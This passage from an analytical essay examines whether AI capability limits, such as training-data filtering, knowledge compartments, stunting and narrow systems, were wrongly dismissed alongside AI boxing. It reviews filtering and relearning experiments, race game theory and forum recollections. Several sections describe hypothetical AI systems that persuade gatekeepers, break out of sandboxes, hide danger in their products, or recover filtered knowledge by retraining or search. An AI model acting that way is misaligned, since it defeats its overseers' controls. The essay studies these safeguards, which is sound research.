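Researchers then retrained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens about the missing subject. The models resisted relearning it far better than models with safeguards added after training. Earlier safeguards of that kind had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Some failed even when the retraining text was ordinary Wikipedia articles, which restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

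O'Brien and colleagues note that this is little retraining in absolute terms, since each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training text, because the researchers who assembled the test and its documents reported spending more than $200,000.

Anthropic published a smaller result the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The model's score on questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would give 25. It therefore lost a third of the 8.7 points it had scored above chance. Its scores on tests of harmless abilities did not drop significantly.

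This is encouraging about side effects but weak evidence of safety, because the unfiltered model had little harmful knowledge to lose and the filtered one kept two-thirds of it. Nobody retrained the model to see whether the lost knowledge came back. The experiment also showed how hard it is to choose a filter. The classifier that did best on sample documents slightly increased the model's harmful knowledge when the researchers used it as a second check on real training data. They suspect that the samples were too unlike real documents because language models had written them.

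### Removing words, or storing them separately

Removing a whole document from the training data also discards everything else in it, such as the rest of a war history that has one paragraph on treating wounds. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities.

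Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. After document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. It kept its ability in the humanities and other sciences, except for a slight decline in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

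That loss matters to the protein laboratory, which needs a model that is excellent at biology but ignorant of how to cause an epidemic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) say in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that it may be impossible for any method of this kind to separate two abilities that rely largely on the same knowledge.

Their own method gives a model a small extra compartment for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology compartment always learns from it, while the shared part of the network learns only some of the time. Deleting the compartment after training removes most of what the model knows about virology. In a model of 800 million parameters with compartments for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language, the method worked about as well as filtering. One training run also gave 16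 models, because each of the four compartments could be kept or deleted.

Compartments also work better than filtering when labels are incomplete. When the researchers labelled only half of the training text, a filtered model still reached the level that an ordinary model reaches after 85 per cent of its training on the subjects that filtering was meant to remove. With compartments, the figure was 60 per cent. The model still seems to have stored most of what it learned from unlabelled virology papers in the virology compartment.

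This is a capability limit if the developer deletes the compartment before publishing the model, because users who want the knowledge then have to train it back in. If the developer keeps the compartment and switches it off for most customers, it is a limit on access, because anyone who breaks into the system can switch it on again. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that none of the company's production models use the method, and that they may never use it.

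These experiments all removed knowledge of a particular subject. A gatekeeper would care more about an AI's understanding of people, which none of them removed and which is much harder to filter out because most human writing reflects it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive its makers, but they haven't tested the idea.

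### How quickly retraining restores the knowledge

Filtering a subject out of the training data seems to work better as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on that subject widened with size, as did Roland and colleagues. But Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed proportionally less retraining to close the gap.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) offers an explanation for both trends. Some of its experiments used models that learned chess from records of games, including several trained only on games in which nobody was ever in check. When these models faced their first check, they ranked the move the player had actually made above every other legal reply in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models that had trained on checks.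 The models that had not trained on checks still gave a lot of weight to illegal moves, but they had learned from the rest of the game much of what makes a good reply.

In a related experiment, Marosi and Antal let models read the replies to check without training them to predict those replies, then later added that training. The models needed less than 1 per cent of the data that a new model would need to reach the same level, or 3 to 7.5 per cent counting a short warm-up on other data. Marosi and Antal also taught the same models an equally difficult rule with scrambled answers. This took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real rule. The models therefore learned this particular skill quickly because they already had most of it. Models that were better at everything else needed less data to learn the skill.

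The chess example probably overstates the problem for some kinds of knowledge. A player can work out the right reply to a check from how the pieces move, but nobody could work out the properties of a particular virus from general reading. Still, a model with 7 billion parameters recovered a programming language in much the same way after filtering had removed nearly all of it.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make recovery harder. They filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the filtered documents in one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

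| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.47 million tokens |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression multiplied the number of tokens required for the largest model by about 20, with very little loss of general capability, and its advantage grew with model size. The totals are still tiny, since 100,000 tokens is about one short novel and 2.09 million is about twenty short novels.

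These figures look much worse than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers after retraining on other medical papers, so some of the recovery may have come from learning how such papers are written. *Deep Ignorance* tested models with questions about specific facts. Its figure is better evidence about whether a model would know an answer, but neither test shows whether the model could help someone carry out a complicated project.

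Results comparing unlearning with filtering are mixed. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, unlearning took a thirteenth as much text to undo as token removal, and about two-thirds as much as document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found unlearning slightly harder to undo than document filtering. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that facts a model has supposedly lost can still appear in its answers to questions that take several steps of reasoning.

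O'Brien worries in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while and then fail as models improve.

### A model with an open book

Nobody needs to retrain a model to give it missing facts. They can put a document in front of it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did badly when they had to answer from memory, but did well when each question came with the summary that contained its answer. Filtering had removed facts about biology, but the models could still understand and use those facts when they were supplied with the question.

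Keeping a model ignorant of published facts is a very weak limit on its capability if it has a search engine, because it may find them in seconds. The limit lasts longer if the knowledge is secret or has to be learned through practice.

A developer who wants the model to stay ignorant therefore also has to control what it can read, which is an access limit. The developer might block some searches, or keep a library of sensitive papers that only approved researchers can use. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) proposes a second round of training that teaches a model to avoid searches that would recover the removed knowledge, but to keep using its tools for everything else. This safeguard depends on the model behaving as trained, so it would be wise to block those searches from outside too.

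O'Brien and colleagues had some success with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. After this treatment, their filtered models could no longer use the summaries. But when the researchers combined retraining with open documents, every defence they tried failed.

All of this is much easier for a company that runs the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the model, users can give it any document. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help, so the added danger may be small. That argument is weaker if the model can explain and combine papers that the reader wouldn't understand.

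### Whether limits survive competition

A company gives up little by removing knowledge of weapons, because few customers want it and the experiments found almost no loss in other abilities. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of a model it released for anyone to download. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune the large companies could easily filter their data but are too secretive for outsiders to know whether they do.

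Limits on generality or independence are much harder to keep, because customers pay for those abilities and Gwern's argument that agents outperform tools applies fully. Carlsmith's analysis of restraint concerns the pace of the whole field, but it is useful here because a company that limits its best system also risks falling behind.

A company with a lead can use it to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead, but only until its rivals catch up. If it drops out of the race instead, the others continue without it. He therefore thinks restraint by one company will often be inadequate, and that laws or agreements have to cover its rivals too.

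Carlsmith argues that such a race may not be a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it, when rushing could kill everyone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. In his example, the chance of causing extinction is 50 per cent if you build superintelligence first and 60 per cent if your rival does, and the eventual risk is 10 per cent if you both hold back. Suppose that surviving is worth 1 to you in a world you lead, 0.5 in one your rival leads, and 0.75 if the outcome is shared. Suppose also that if you both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

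| Expected value to you | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.35 |

You do better by matching your rival, whether they hold back or rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. With these risks, matching a rival who holds back is better as long as you value the rival's world at more than a ninth of your own. The outcome can then depend on what each side expects the other to do.

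The table also shows how restraint could fail. A rival who thinks the risk is imaginary sees no danger in rushing, and will rush whatever you do. Carlsmith adds that an international agreement might concentrate power in a few hands, or let authoritarian governments get ahead by breaking it. He still supports trying for restraint, but is most hopeful about regulation within a single country.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied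 an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

The two companies thus promised to take the step that sets them back least in the race, and left the pace of development to an agreement that Meta may not want. The evaluators could still matter for capability limits. Carlsmith sees computing power as a promising basis for enforcing restraint, because advanced chips come from few suppliers. But counting chips doesn't show whether a company used them to train a narrow protein designer or a general agent, or what it left out of the training data. Someone would need access to the company to check.

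## Were capability limits dismissed by association with boxing?

Competition explains why companies avoid limits on generality and independence, but it is a weaker explanation for researchers who fear advanced AI and have good reason to welcome such limits. One proposed explanation is that people had concluded that boxing fails and applied that conclusion to other restrictions without a separate argument.

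The charge combines two claims:

1. Critics rejected capability limits with arguments that apply only to boxing.
2. Researchers did less work on capability limits as a result.

There are three alternatives to the explanation that capability limits were dismissed by association with boxing. Critics may have objected to the limits themselves, the limits may have cost companies too much, or researchers may never have dropped them, in which case there is little to explain. More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, critics could have misused the case against boxing to dismiss capability limits without persuading anyone.

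An objection to capability limits is independent of boxing if it would still make sense had nobody proposed boxing. The objection that a system will be too weak to be useful passes this test, but the objection that it will persuade its gatekeeper fails when the system is a program that only returns protein sequences. Some objections apply to both approaches. A boxed system and a limited one could each produce a harmful molecule, for example, so a critic can fairly raise that objection against both.

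### A heading that covers both kinds of limit

Bostrom's category of capability control includes both boxing and stunting, which makes it easy to dismiss limits on capability along with boxing. EA Forum's *Capability control method*, a short reference entry, also lists the two side by side. Other writers name the whole category after one of the methods in it. One map of Bostrom's argument calls it "capability containment", and a current encyclopaedia article gives "AI confinement" as another name for capability control.

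That article's verdict has also broadened. An older version of the text, on the website Knowledge (XXG), describes "boxing" as at best an adjunct to motivation selection for controlling a superintelligence. In the current version, the same sentence is about "AI capability control". The reason given just before it is still that a more intelligent system is more likely to escape, which is a reason to distrust boxes.

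This edit is the clearest written sign that a judgement about boxing was extended to capability control as a whole, but it may be weak evidence. The older text mentioned escaping "capability control methods" and then drew a conclusion only about boxing, so an editor may just have wanted the two sentences to match. The article also deals mainly with off-switches, oracles and sandboxes, and hardly discusses stunting. Newcomers may learn the categories from an encyclopaedia, but we can't tell from its wording why researchers chose their projects.

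*Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes, also assesses boxing and stunting together. It raises the concern that a less careful group would overtake the careful one. This concern is unrelated to escape and applies to a stunted system as much as to a boxed one, so assessing the two methods together can be fair to both.

LessWrong's entry for boxing has been even less selective. One version in its revision history includes resetting the AI's memory, building an oracle and "motivational control" among the strategies for keeping an AI in its box. Work on what AI systems want became the centre of the field even though motivational control was listed there, so sharing a heading with boxing wasn't enough to discredit a method. The loose headings probably confused some readers, but they can't by themselves explain what researchers chose to study.

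### What forum participants remember

Some time after the WebGPT dispute, a forum participant asked why people had given up on boxing. The questioner accepted that nobody could contain a superintelligence but thought that people could still hinder one, and compared it to the chess program Stockfish. The program could beat the questioner a hundred times in a row without its queen, but usually lost if it had to play without its rooks as well. (This is an access limit, since Stockfish plays as well as ever and would win again if it got its pieces back.)

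Another participant replied that people had debated boxing ten or fifteen years earlier. Yudkowsky then played his secret game twice for money and won both times. After that, by this account, the community mostly stopped talking about boxing and nobody urged the laboratories to box their systems, so OpenAI was under no pressure to keep its models off the web or even to explain its precautions. The participant thought the community was too dismissive of partial solutions.

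The record differs on several points. Yudkowsky reports in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he played five games and lost the last two. The two games the participant remembered took place in 2002, about twenty years before the thread. Chalmers and Yampolskiy published their confinement proposals years after those games, and more than half of the posts LessWrong readers have tagged as about boxing date from 2022 or later.

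The participant had warned that they were writing from memory and were fairly new to the community. The mistake about the games is also easy to make, because another version of the LessWrong entry mentions only that Yudkowsky won his first two. A fuller version explains that the person playing the AI didn't always get out.

The missing losses matter because the two wins alone make the games look decisive. The games didn't convince everyone who lost to Yudkowsky. One gatekeeper who had released him later wrote that he still favoured boxing where it made sense. The gatekeeper in the only high-stakes game that Yudkowsky won recalled planning to ignore the money because they were curious about his method, and doubted that he could beat anyone with a real reason to keep the box shut.

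A third participant in the thread called the short history inaccurate. This participant said people broadly agreed that boxing could not hold an AI for long if capabilities kept improving, but disagreed about whether to box systems anyway in the hope of gaining a few months or even years. The participant thought it reasonable to keep AIs off the internet.

The reply is also a recollection, but it fits the published record better, because Babcock and colleagues accepted in 2017 that no box would last and still wanted to build good ones. The reply doesn't fully answer the complaint, though, because a community can be divided over a temporary measure and still do very little to promote it.

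Both accounts are about boxing, mostly whether a temporary box is worth having, and contain little about capability limits. They support the charge that capability limits were dismissed by association only if we also assume that narrow systems and filtered training data were treated the same way as temporary boxes.

### Cases where the verdict spread

Other comments come closer to showing that capability limits were dismissed by association with boxing. In a thread from after ChatGPT gained plugins, one participant described a plan from the year before that combined a capability limit with a box. Developers would train a general AI on data that contained nothing about humans or computers, then test it in a sandbox. They could sell the games or artwork it made, after checking them, and let alignment researchers study the AI.

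According to the participant, people worried about AI safety replied that the plan might gain a little time but would not work for the most superhuman systems. They argued that such a system would see through its simulated world, break out of any sandbox and hide something dangerous in its products. A few months later, some of the same people decided that the plan was reasonable compared with what companies were doing.

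That reply concerns both the sandbox and the filtered data, because a system that recognises it is in a simulation has also worked out what its makers left out of the data. The critics seem to have judged the filtered data by the standard they applied to the sandbox, that a safeguard must hold against any possible superintelligence. Both halves of the plan fail that standard. Another commenter in the thread objected to it, and thought that people should patch an imperfect safeguard instead of throwing it away.

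Readers of the thread also raised objections unrelated to boxing. One asked how a system with no knowledge of people could make anything people would want to buy, and whether it could deduce that people exist from the rest of its data. The participant replied that such a system could still design landscapes or board games, and that a narrow system that doesn't act on its own would be better for medical research.

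The most direct report of dismissal by association comes from a participant with experience of safety-critical engineering methods. In many stories about AI catastrophe, the system breaks into a factory or a computer network. This participant had suggested making such things harder to break into, and reported that people usually answered that this would be boxing, and everybody knows boxing doesn't work. If people did answer this way, they were wrong, because a factory is worth protecting even if a gatekeeper can be persuaded to let an AI out. Secure factories would also help after an escape. But protecting a factory limits what an AI can reach, so these people would have been dismissing one access limit because of another, rather than dismissing a limit on capability.

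In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, written before Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky dismisses proposals to box an AI together with proposals to "just make an AI that does X" and plans for communities of AIs that keep one another in check. He doesn't explain the flaws of each, which he says would be a long story every time. His general rule is that people should distrust any solution that seems to take only an ordinary effort, because making an AI friendly looks impossible.

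That supports the charge in one respect, since he sets several approaches aside without an argument specific to any of them. But his rule doesn't depend on the failure of boxes, and he would apply it to a narrow AI even if nobody had thought of boxing. A reader who met the rule in an essay largely about the AI-box games could easily think he set narrow AI aside because boxes fail.

### Objections to the limits themselves

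Critics said a good deal about capability limits in particular, so they were not relying only on the association with boxing. Bostrom argued that stunting a system too little would leave it dangerous and stunting it too much would make it useless. Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky's tool AI proposal in a separate essay.

Readers also debated stunting in the comments on *Superintelligence 13* in December 2014. The group's organiser asked whether it would be easier or harder to find the right amount of stunting if an AI had many abilities at different levels. One reader proposed a list of forbidden subjects, including programming languages, chip design and genetics. The reader argued that a system that had never seen computer code would not know how to attack a network if it escaped, and that even a moderately superintelligent one might need several weeks to learn. The reader accepted that this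 would be of limited use but thought it a safe way to begin.

Another reader doubted that the list would work. The reader argued that understanding structured instructions is probably part of general intelligence, so nobody could remove it and keep the rest. The system might also build a stronger intelligence in its working memory without changing its own program. Both are objections to a capability limit, and later experiments studied a related problem by testing how much a model can recover after developers filter its training data.

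Another participant in the same discussion noticed a gap in Bostrom's division. It was unclear whether building something that thinks well but isn't an agent counted as capability control, because the book seemed to assume that intelligent things are agents. The shared heading may therefore have harmed proposals like Karnofsky's less directly than the charge suggests, by leaving them no obvious place in Bostrom's scheme.

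Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents a conversation about an AI that only answers questions. Alice thinks it sounds safe. Bob asks what happens if its makers get its goals wrong and it starts pursuing something else. He argues that its safety depends on how well they can give it a stable goal of only answering questions, which is hard to define. This first objection is about the AI's goals, and it would also apply to an unboxed oracle.

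The conversation ends with a very restricted machine, which only certifies that it has proved chosen theorems from the standard axioms of set theory. LessWrong's entry on boxed AI treats this as an example of the central difficulty of boxing, which is to find a channel that can't manipulate people but still carries something important. It may be possible to get such certificates out of a box safely, but nobody knows how to save the world with them. This difficulty closely resembles Bostrom's dilemma about stunting, and critics could have reached either one without the other.

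Arbital is a website that explains alignment ideas, many of them in Yudkowsky's words. The AI Alignment Forum's copy of its entry *Limited AGI* adds a practical obstacle to limiting capabilities. Developers need a good understanding of a system's internal processes before they can know which abilities can be separated cleanly. A box doesn't require this knowledge, since it is meant to hold the system whatever goes on inside. This obstacle is specific to capability limits, and in this respect it makes them harder than boxing.

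### Work on limited systems continued

There is good evidence for the rival explanation that researchers never dropped capability limits. Even Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of boxing, was promoting research on limits in 2016, a year from which LessWrong has no posts tagged as being about boxing. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) reported that MIRI and related organisations had recently become more interested in sponsoring technical work on task-based AI, which carries out short-term goals that its users set, one at a time, and doesn't make long-term plans of its own. The test case was an AI that could paint all cars pink without going on to fill the universe with pink cars.

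LessWrong's entry on task-based AI suggests that limits might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult" while still leaving the AI enough power for a pivotal act.

The fear that an AI could persuade its gatekeepers seems to have led researchers to propose a limit on capability rather than dismiss such limits. The Alignment Forum entry describes a type of task-based AI called a "behaviorist genie", which would not model human minds, or would do so only in very limited ways. Such a system could understand matter well enough to invent new technology but would know little about how to manipulate its user.

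Arbital also classes mild optimisation, which includes designs like Taylor's quantilizer, as a very general kind of limit. It describes low-impact systems, which are designed to avoid large effects on the world, as a mixture of a limit and a goal. One forum commenter thought a limited, low-impact system was a better choice for the first powerful AI than one that tries to work out and pursue everything humanity would want. Developers might have only a year or two to act, and if either design was 95 per cent right, the commenter expected the limited one to do far less harm.

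The forum post *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* responds to Stuart Armstrong's reduced-impact proposal, which would stop a superintelligence from changing the world too much. It asks why anyone would go to such lengths when people really only want a system at or slightly above human level. In a comment on a review of *LOVE in a simbox*, Cannell's work on simulated worlds, a reader hopes that developers can limit how much a model can do and how fast it learns, so that a test environment can hold it. This reader wants capability limits partly to make boxing work.

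Even the complaint about unprotected factories appeared in a thread where people were asked for principles for a "Bounded Thing", an AI that does one task without destroying the world. Many sent in lists. *Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled* expands a comment on a similar request from Yudkowsky, who had imagined a world that had plans for a limited AI but would build it only in an emergency.

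More recently, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* scores an agent on five things in strict order of priority: deference to people, keeping its off-switch available, truthfulness, low impact and a bounded reward for its task. Success on a later item can't make up for failure on an earlier one, so the agent can't justify a large side effect by doing its task better.

Christiano's position in the WebGPT dispute is even harder to reconcile with the idea that capability limits were dismissed by association with boxing, because in arguing against boxing he also argued for less capable models.

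These examples disprove the strong form of the charge, that the field abandoned capability limits along with boxes. They don't show how much work on those limits there would have been without the old debate. Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the Singularity Institute had published practically nothing on tool AI, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that interest had recently grown, so the field may have somewhat neglected capability limits between the AI-box games and 2016. By 2022 Yudkowsky had concluded that no weak system could perform a pivotal act. If interest fell again after that, his conclusion could explain the decline without any link to boxing.

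### Cost or resemblance

If companies neglected capability limits because of the association with boxing, the restrictions they neglected most should be those that most resemble boxing. If commercial incentives were the reason, they should have most neglected the most expensive restrictions, whether or not those resemble boxing.

| | Cheap for the developer | Expensive for the developer |
|---|---|---|
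| Resembles boxing | Sandboxes for coding agents: common | Complete isolation: rare |
| Doesn't resemble boxing | Filtering out knowledge of weapons: some developers do it | Narrow or passive systems in place of general agents: uncommon |

Companies' choices seem to depend more on what they would give up than on whether a limit resembles boxing. They use coding sandboxes, which are small boxes, because they give up little by doing so. They still prefer to sell general agents rather than narrow systems, even though a narrow system looks nothing like a box. One participant in the forum threads regretted that nobody had pushed for simulated test worlds, but expected companies to resist the idea because they want the most capable systems they can get.

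Four examples are too few to settle the matter, and they concern companies, while the charge is mainly about researchers. But the two groups overlap. *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field, argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the last decade, and helped the three leading companies do so in the name of safety. If so, commercial incentives could have steered researchers towards studying safeguards that don't make a product less useful. A commenter on a companion post, also called *What just happened?*, thought the author underrated a simpler cause, that people, including those at MIRI, are bad at strategy.

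### The objections to each approach

The published arguments suggest the following classification. "Both" means that critics objected to the approach itself and also reused an objection to boxing.

| Approach | Main objections | Source of the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Stunting | Too little is dangerous and too much is useless; a superintelligence would escape capability control | Both |
| Filtered training data | The system may infer or relearn the missing facts; it would break out of any sandbox | Both |
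| Oracles | "Only answer questions" is hard to define as a goal; the answers may manipulate people | Both |
| Tool AI | People can't check its reasons; agents do better | Independent |
| Many separate services | The combination may behave like an agent | Independent |
| Quantilizers | The guarantee weakens with harder or repeated searches | Independent |
| Task-based and low-impact systems | It is hard to define a bounded task or a small effect | Independent |
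| Scientist AI | The guarantee describes unlimited training | Independent |

Each of these approaches faced at least some objections that were not borrowed from boxing. Applying boxing's objections to oracles is mostly fair, because most designs put the oracle in a box. It is least fair for stunting, which Yampolskiy's verdict covered although none of his examples did. The approaches that faced only objections of their own are mostly those whose inventors carefully distinguished them from boxing, as Karnofsky and Drexler did. This pattern fits the idea that a proposal's name affects how people criticise it, though these proposals also differ from boxing in substance.

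### What would test the charge better

Forum comments can show that a mistake happened. If one person reports hearing that protecting a factory is boxing, somebody probably said it. But the comments can't show how often people said it, because those who feel ignored have more reason to write than those who never noticed a problem. They also can't show that anybody dropped a project. Most of the participants quoted here were describing other people's reasons, and none named a researcher who had given up work on capability limits because of the AI-box games.

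Memory is a weak source even for people who were present. The commenter on *What just happened?* argued that extra donations to MIRI in 2016 would have funded an attempt to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team. Yudkowsky wrote in March that year that MIRI was growing more interested in limited, task-based systems. MIRI may have had both plans, but either account alone would be misleading. The same commenter also searched the comments on Karnofsky's 2012 essay and found further examples there, which is a better method than relying on memory.

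To test systematically whether capability limits were dismissed by association with boxing, researchers could collect every paper and post that rejects such a limit and record the reason and the source it cites. If a rejection of stunting cites only Vinge's prisoner or the AI-box games, its objection comes from the case against boxing. Two people who don't know the study's purpose should classify each reason separately, because anyone who expects to find dismissal by association can read it into an ambiguous sentence.

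Citations would test the first claim but not the second, since a bad argument may have had no effect. The most useful records for testing the second are grant applications and reviewers' reports. When a funder turns down a project, some work doesn't happen, and the reviewer has usually written down why. Funders could release these reasons without names. If reviewers often objected that containment doesn't work when the project didn't involve containment, the charge would have strong support. If they wrote instead that the resulting system would be too weak or that no company would use it, that would support one of the rival explanations. The records would still omit researchers who expected a refusal and never applied.

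An experiment could measure the effect of the name directly. Researchers would read the same proposal for a model without knowledge of people or computers, randomly titled "containment" or "training data selection", and decide whether to fund it. If 40 per cent would fund it as "training data selection" and 25 per cent as "containment", a study with about 150 researchers in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But it would measure attitudes today, and the people who decided what to work on in 2012 may have thought differently.
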